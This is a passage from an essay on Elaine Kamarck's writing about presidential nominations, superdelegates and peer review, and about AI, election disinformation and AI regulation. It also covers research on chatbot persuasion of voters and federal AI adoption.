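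Candidates' principles on delegate rules tend to follow their interests. In 1980 Ted Kennedy, who was trailing Carter, wanted to free all delegates to vote as they liked. Soon afterwards, Kennedy's supporters attacked the idea of superdelegates, who would have that freedom, as undemocratic. "There's no ideological consistency there," Kamarck said of this in her interview with Marcetic, *One of the Inventors of Superdelegates Explains Why They Were Created*.

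*The Party Decides*, a 2008 book by four political scientists, argued that the reforms had changed less than they seemed to, because party insiders still controlled nominations through what they did in the years before the primaries. Kamarck thought this was about right until 2016, when Republicans nominated Donald Trump over the objections of many of their leaders.

### The case for peer review

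Kamarck's answer to Trump's nomination was an old idea, "peer review" of candidates. In 1981 the Democrats set up the Hunt Commission to bring elected officials back into the nominating process, after a convention at which no senator, governor or member of the House had been a delegate. Kamarck took part as Mondale's representative. The political scientist Austin Ranney told the commission that the party had lost peer review, a phrase he took from the journalist David Broder. Ranney meant the judgement of people who know the candidates personally and have seen them decide under stress when to stand firm and when to compromise. The commission created superdelegates to provide that judgement.

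Kamarck argues that Americans expect peers to judge whether doctors and electricians are competent, but do not ask the same for presidents. Most other democracies have a form of peer review, because a prime minister has usually spent years working with the colleagues who choose the party's leader. In *Populism and Democratic Institutional Design*, the law professors Gardbaum and Pildes also contrast peer review with the American system, which they call purely populist. They think Trump would probably not have become president without the changes of the 1970s.

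The democratic objection is that party leaders should not be able to overrule millions of voters. It became popular in 2008, when Obama's campaign feared that superdelegates would give Hillary Clinton a nomination she had not won in the primaries. In a Pew poll that March, 63 percent said superdelegates should back whoever had won the most support from voters, and 32 percent said they should choose the candidate they thought best. Bernie Sanders's supporters raised the objection again in 2016. They also complained that an early lead among superdelegates makes a candidate look like the winner before most people have voted.

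Kamarck accepts that this concern is fair but replies that Obama overcame such a lead and that Clinton won most of the other delegates in 2016 anyway. Superdelegates had never overturned the result of the primaries. Kamarck sees them as a safeguard for emergencies and gives the example of John Edwards, who ran in 2008 while hiding an affair. If Edwards had won enough delegates by spring and the affair had become public in summer, somebody would have had to find a replacement.

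Kamarck also points out that voters elect party leaders. This is true of governors and members of Congress, but not of the DNC members, including Kamarck, who make up much of the group. Brookings' *Voters need help* gives a better reply, which is that billionaires and the media still influence who can compete when party professionals have no say. It also cites surveys in which most Americans support giving parties and professionals a voice. This is compatible with the Pew result, since people can want advice from party leaders without wanting to give them a veto.

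It is harder to show that peers choose well. Superdelegates overwhelmingly supported Mondale in 1984, the first time they voted, and he lost in a landslide. Kamarck told Marcetic that any Democrat would have lost that year and that a candidate like McGovern might have done worse. She may be right, but then the result is not evidence for superdelegates either.

After 2016 the Democratic Party set up a Unity Reform Commission to reduce the influence of superdelegates. Kamarck was a member, according to Brookings' *Re-inserting peer review in the American presidential nomination process*. The commission proposed binding DNC members to the result in their state but leaving governors and members of Congress, who have the best claim to be a candidate's peers, free to vote as they chose. DNC members had to approve the change, and they disliked being put in a separate class. Partly for that reason,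 on 25 August 2018 they instead adopted the rule that still keeps all superdelegates from deciding the first ballot.

Kamarck sets out three ways to restore peer review. One is to keep superdelegates and have the Republicans adopt them. Another is to copy Massachusetts, where Democratic candidates for statewide office need 15 percent of the vote at a party convention to get on the primary ballot. She thinks this would be very hard to organise nationally.

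The third and most practical proposal is a vote of confidence before the primaries. Members of Congress and of each party's national committee would give up their convention votes. In return, they would question the candidates in private and vote on whether each was fit for the job, and could approve more than one. A candidate who fell below a threshold of perhaps 15 percent could still run but could not join the televised debates. Voters would still make the final choice, which answers much of the objection that such a vote is undemocratic.

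Kamarck admits that peer review might not have stopped Trump. Republican leaders warned against him in 2016, and many primary voters supported him because they wanted to send those leaders a message. Peer review also protects a party only while its leaders are willing to reject a candidate their voters like, and by 2024 most Republicans in Congress had endorsed Trump, so he would have passed easily.

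### Biden's withdrawal and the 2028 rules

The Democrats faced something like the Edwards example in 2024. Joe Biden had no serious opponent in the primaries and won nearly all the delegates. Then, on 27 June, he did so badly in a debate with Trump that many Democrats doubted he could win or serve another term. Party leaders and members of Congress pressed him to step aside. He withdrew on 21 July and endorsed Vice President Kamala Harris. The delegates nominated her, and she lost to Trump in November.

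Supporters of peer review can say that Biden's colleagues dealt with a problem that the primaries had not. They did so without a first-ballot vote for superdelegates, which suggests that informal pressure can sometimes be enough. But most of these colleagues had backed Biden before the primaries, when a vote of confidence would have been most useful. They had far better access to him than voters did, and either missed the problem or kept quiet about it.

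Critics of superdelegates worry that the party replaced the candidate voters had chosen with one who had not run in that year's primaries. Defenders of the change say that voters had elected the delegates and that there was little time for anything else. Harris's defeat does not show which side is right, because nobody knows how Biden, or the winner of a contested primary, would have done.

The party will again decide who can join its debates for the 2028 primaries, but not by asking officeholders. According to Klawans (2026), in *What are Democrats planning for their 2028 primaries?*, candidates will have to meet polling and funding thresholds, which the party has not yet set. Under the Democratic National Committee's *2028 Democratic Primary Process* (2026), they must also sign a pledge to denounce primary advertising by super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums, and by "dark money" groups,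 which can hide their donors. These requirements measure popularity and limit the influence of money, but they do not assess whether a candidate could do the job.

The order of states has changed as well. South Carolina will vote first, on 22 January 2028, and Iowa has lost its early place, AP (2026) reported. When the rules committee discussed the calendar in late 2025, Kamarck raised the problem of state legislatures, particularly those under Republican control, according to the Washington Examiner. State law usually sets the date of a primary, so the party may need its opponents' help to carry out the order it chooses. This qualifies Kamarck's claim in WAMC's *The mind boggling story of our arcane and convoluted primary politics* (2016) that parties, not the law, control nominations. The courts leave parties largely free to write their own rules, but a party that relies on state-run primaries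 cannot always carry them out alone.

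## How Kamarck came to write on AI

Kamarck came to write about AI through elections. In 2018 Brookings ran a series of papers on the future of AI, and Kamarck contributed *Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy*, on how foreign governments and rival campaigns might use AI to mislead voters. About half of the paper is about Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, and the rest is about what AI could add to such attacks and how to stop them.

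### Russia and the 2016 election

Kamarck took the main idea from Joseph Nye, her former dean at Harvard. Nye contrasted hard power, such as military force, with soft power, which he defined as "getting others to want the outcomes that you want". Kamarck argued that Russia had used soft power malevolently by persuading and deceiving American voters in order to damage their democracy.

Nye, by contrast, classed the hostile use of deceptive information as a kind of hard power in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2018, because deception leaves people little choice. His classification fits the facts better, because followers of Russia's fake accounts thought they were listening to fellow Americans and had not been attracted to anything of Russia's own.

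Foreign governments had taken sides in American elections before 2016. In 1800, France preferred Thomas Jefferson's party and England preferred John Adams's. Kamarck thought Russia's interference in 2016 was different because Russia also wanted Americans to lose faith in elections. The Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Black activists. One, "Woke Blacks", told followers they would be better off not voting. Another, "Blacktivist", bought Instagram advertisements for Jill Stein, the Green candidate. Supporters of Bernie Sanders saw false stories that Hillary Clinton had armed ISIS or murdered political opponents.

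Kamarck suggested that these messages helped lower Black turnout, which fell by more than 12 percent in both Michigan and Wisconsin. In Wayne County, which includes Detroit, Clinton won 76,402 fewer votes than Barack Obama had in 2012. Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes. Kamarck accepted that Clinton lacked Obama's appeal to Black voters, but pointed out that Black turnout had risen in 2000 and 2004, when the Democratic nominees were two uncharismatic white men. She therefore considered Russia "a likely suspect".

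Black turnout in 2016 had roughly returned to its level before Obama ran, which makes the fall from 2012 less mysterious. In Census Bureau surveys, it was about 60 percent in 2004, 66 percent in 2012 and just under 60 percent in 2016.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested the influence of Russian posts more directly. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month, the average user saw about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Users who saw more Russian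 posts were no more likely to switch from Clinton to Trump or a third party, or to decide not to vote.

This does not rule out Kamarck's suggestion. The study covers only Twitter, it cannot establish cause, and its main results pool all respondents, so it could have missed an effect on Black voters in Detroit. But Kamarck showed only that Russia tried to lower Black turnout and that Black turnout fell. She had no direct evidence that the Russian campaign caused the drop. Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign can succeed through the reaction it provokes in the target country. If Russia wanted Americans to doubt their elections, an exaggerated belief in Russia's influence would help.

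### Persuasion in real time

Kamarck then made three forecasts about AI, one of them about persuasion. In 2016 a campaign had to identify wavering voters and send them a suitable message. Kamarck expected AI to do both in a single phone call, detecting the voter's concern and answering it at once. It would also learn from each call which messages worked. She compared this to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second.

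Chatbots can now change political views in conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, and the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Someone can move from 10 to 14 on the scale and still vote for Trump, so the result does not mean that 3.9 percent of voters changed sides. As Nature Asia (2025) noted, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so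 a real campaign might get different results.

A much larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why chatbots persuade. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points out of 100. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o had 41 percent more effect than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

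Personal information about the voter added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. Models did best when they packed their replies with factual claims. The small effect of personal information is evidence against targeting people with personal data more than against Kamarck's own idea, which was to answer a worry when the voter raises it, as any conversation allows. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

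The experiments also tested something close to Kamarck's learning machine. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, but only about 0.6 for models that large companies had already refined.

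Kamarck imagined a machine that would try one lie after another until something worked. In the experiments, telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Models also became less accurate, without being told to invent anything, when supplying a lot of facts. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when the model was instructed to argue with information, compared with 78 percent otherwise. A campaign could therefore mislead many voters without intending to.

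Newer experiments challenge Kamarck's belief that voters "respond best to real people". In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000, but the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

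The AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who had since been coached. The debates were all in text, so a canvasser on a doorstep may still do better, because nobody can take in several hundred spoken words at once.

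Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so part of the forecast has come true. It is less clear how many voters will stay in these conversations if they aren't paid to.

### Faked video and altered counts

Kamarck also expected faked videos to appear just before a vote. In 2018 researchers could already alter a speaker's mouth to fit new words, although they needed a lot of footage of the person. Kamarck thought whoever released a convincing fake 48 hours before election day would probably gain from it, but was less sure that later fakes would work as well.

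Something very similar happened in Slovakia in September 2023, when a fake audio recording spread two days before the election. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. Nobody has shown that the recording made it lose, but Kamarck was right about the method and the timing.

The third forecast, about vote counts, has less to support it. Candidates know roughly how each precinct votes, so crude fraud stands out. Kamarck warned that AI could break into a state's counting system and make changes too small to notice. There is no known case of this in an American election. Kamarck also overlooks paper ballots, which most American voters now use. Officials can count a random sample by hand and compare it with the machine's total. A large enough sample can expose a false result even when it looks plausible.

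By 2024 Kamarck was putting more effort into explaining why vote counts are safe. At a book launch that September, recorded in Brookings' *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024), she described a theory that China had printed 40,000 ballots for Joe Biden and sent them to Arizona. Investigators looked for bamboo in the paper. Kamarck pointed out that the forgers would have needed to know the correct names of every local candidate and get the ballots past observers from both parties. Those safeguards would not stop every cyberattack, but they make it doubtful that anyone could change a result without leaving a trace.

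### Why regulation stalls

In 2018 Kamarck gave four reasons why the government had failed to regulate the internet. Many people believed that cyberspace was beyond the reach of law. They also thought that regulation hindered progress. Most lawmakers were too old to have grown up with the technology and lacked the expertise to write good rules. And rules about political content conflict with the American tradition of free speech.

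Kamarck traced the hostility to regulation partly to the Clinton administration. Its internet policy, led by the adviser Ira Magaziner, relied on civil society, contracts and the market to solve problems. Kamarck was working on the National Performance Review in the White House at the time, but did not say whether she agreed with the policy.

Kamarck called the list of possible remedies "short and somewhat unsatisfactory". It has seven items:

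- government regulation, such as licences for foreign media accounts that spend heavily on promotion
- stronger political parties, which would give their state branches protective technology
- penalties for campaigns that use dirty tricks or keep quiet about tricks that help them
- protection for vote-counting systems
- more human organisers and fact-checkers, so that campaigns do not depend on algorithms alone
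- more intelligence work against foreign interference
- public education in how to judge the news

Kamarck focused most on people inside campaigns, because they are usually the first to notice something odd. For example, John Mattes, who ran a web page for Sanders supporters in San Diego, saw strangers posting attacks on Clinton and traced many of them to Macedonia and Albania. But he passed his findings to a political action committee associated with Clinton, not to her campaign.

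In August 2018, at the same DNC meeting that changed the rule on superdelegates, Kamarck and the former party chair Donna Brazile proposed a resolution urging candidates to tell the public about attacks on the election as soon as possible. Doing so would mean giving up an advantage when campaigns most want one. Kamarck suggested that parties could withhold money from candidates who stayed silent, or that silence could be made a crime. Withholding money is practical, at least for candidates who need it. A criminal case would require proof of what a campaign knew and when, and would probably face a free speech challenge.

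### Disinformation as a business

Kamarck returned to the subject in *Lies that Kill* (Kamarck and West, 2024), written with Darrell West, a Brookings colleague who studies technology and government. The book covers disinformation, or false information spread on purpose, in elections, public health, climate change, race, war and governance. It has more on profit than the 2018 paper, which was mostly about a foreign state with political aims. Organised networks spread false stories across the political spectrum and make money from subscriptions, advertising and merchandise.

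At the launch, West said the profits had surprised him most in the research. He cited the Ku Klux Klan, which raised $25 million in 1924, worth more than $300 million today, partly by making members buy official robes. West also made most of the remarks about generative AI. He said creating convincing fakes had once required technical skill, but anyone could now do it by typing a prompt or filling in a template. This makes false stories cheaper to produce, so it can be worthwhile to deceive even a small audience.

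Kamarck's main example was Alex Jones, a broadcaster who claimed that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook elementary school in Connecticut was fake and that the victims' parents were actors. The parents sued, and the case revealed his business's finances. Kamarck concluded that reformers should remove the profit from disinformation, and suggested that making social media companies register users' real names might be one of the easiest ways to start.

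Requiring real names would help investigators, but it would not have stopped Jones, who broadcast under his own name. It would also expose people with good reasons to hide their identity, such as the activists in authoritarian countries whom Kamarck praised in 2018. South Korea made large websites verify users' names from 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, partly because there was little sign that it had reduced illegal posts. Cutting off advertising and payments would attack the profits more directly.

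Kamarck and West also recommend digital literacy programmes, regulation, and negotiations with countries that harbour people who spread disinformation. Much of Kamarck's own advice at the launch was simply to stop and think before forwarding an outrageous story, especially one about a politician you dislike. Kamarck said "We don't know that yet" when an audience member asked whether literacy programmes worked.

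### Whether AI needs its own laws

Kamarck also said at the launch that AI did not need many new laws. "There's a lot of laws out there that say you can't do this," she told the audience, adding that these needed to be applied to harm on the internet. But in the same talk she approved of state laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), and said that Minnesota could impose a $10,000 fine for putting someone's head on a nude body.

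Older laws do cover a good deal. West listed libel, defamation and consumer fraud, and said the bigger problem was that prosecutors lacked the skills to investigate digital crime. The International Center for Law & Economics makes the related economic argument that nobody yet knows all the uses of AI, so rules written for the technology may ban useful things while missing real harms.

California's experience also supports Kamarck. In 2024 the state passed a law that let people sue over deceptive, digitally altered election material. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it, and that October federal judge John Mendez blocked most of it. He found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, and noted that people could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. He struck the law down in August 2025.

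But older laws often work slowly. Jones began spreading his claims soon after the shooting in 2012, and juries did not decide what he owed the families until 2022. Such a delay doesn't help a candidate who faces a fake video two days before an election. Kamarck warned in 2018 that an election might be over before law enforcement got involved. Defamation law also protects reputations, so it does little about a false story that gives the wrong date for voting. A chatbot that persuades people with mostly accurate claims may not break any law.

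Congress has since decided that older laws left at least one gap. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in the Brookings commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that only quick action by Congress can restore Americans' trust in AI. Their proposal covers far more than disinformation, so it doesn't directly answer Kamarck. On disinformation, Kamarck's position is sound for fraud and defamation but weaker for elections, where a remedy has to come within days.

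### AI inside government

Kamarck seems to have said little in public in 2025 or 2026 about regulating AI or about how federal agencies should use it. She came closest on a panel in May 2025, recorded in Brookings' *The Future of Public Service* (2025), when she said the government did not use technology as efficiently as it should. She had hoped that Elon Musk would bring in a team of very smart people to modernise it, which could save money and reduce the need for staff. Instead, she said, DOGE had done "exactly the opposite". She did not mention AI, so these remarks do not show what she thinks of its use in government.

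*How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), also from Brookings, does address that question. It argues that DOGE made it harder for agencies to adopt AI, although the White House wanted them to. About a quarter of the government's job advertisements for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation when dismissals of probationary employees began. DOGE also presented AI as a way to cut jobs, which gave the remaining staff a reason to resist it. Several courts found that DOGE's staff had looked at private data without showing a legitimate need, which may make agencies more reluctant to share data.

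Later figures from the same researcher complicate this argument. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024, so adoption did not stall in DOGE's first year. The figures don't show whether adoption would have grown faster without the dismissals. Agencies count their own uses, clearer instructions explain some of the growth, and the total leaves out DOGE's own AI projects. Nobody knows how many of the new AI specialists lost their jobs.

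Nearly 60 percent of agencies' AI projects whose stage is known were still pilots or not yet in use. Contractors had worked on 72 percent of the systems in full use for which agencies gave details, so agencies need skilled staff of their own to supervise the contractors. Yet since the start of 2025 the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

Agencies must also report how they test and monitor "high-impact" systems, those whose output is the principal basis for important decisions. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025. The Biden administration's definition had been broader, covering systems that significantly influenced such decisions. Under the new definition, agencies removed the higher-risk label from 32 systems, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law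 enforcement.
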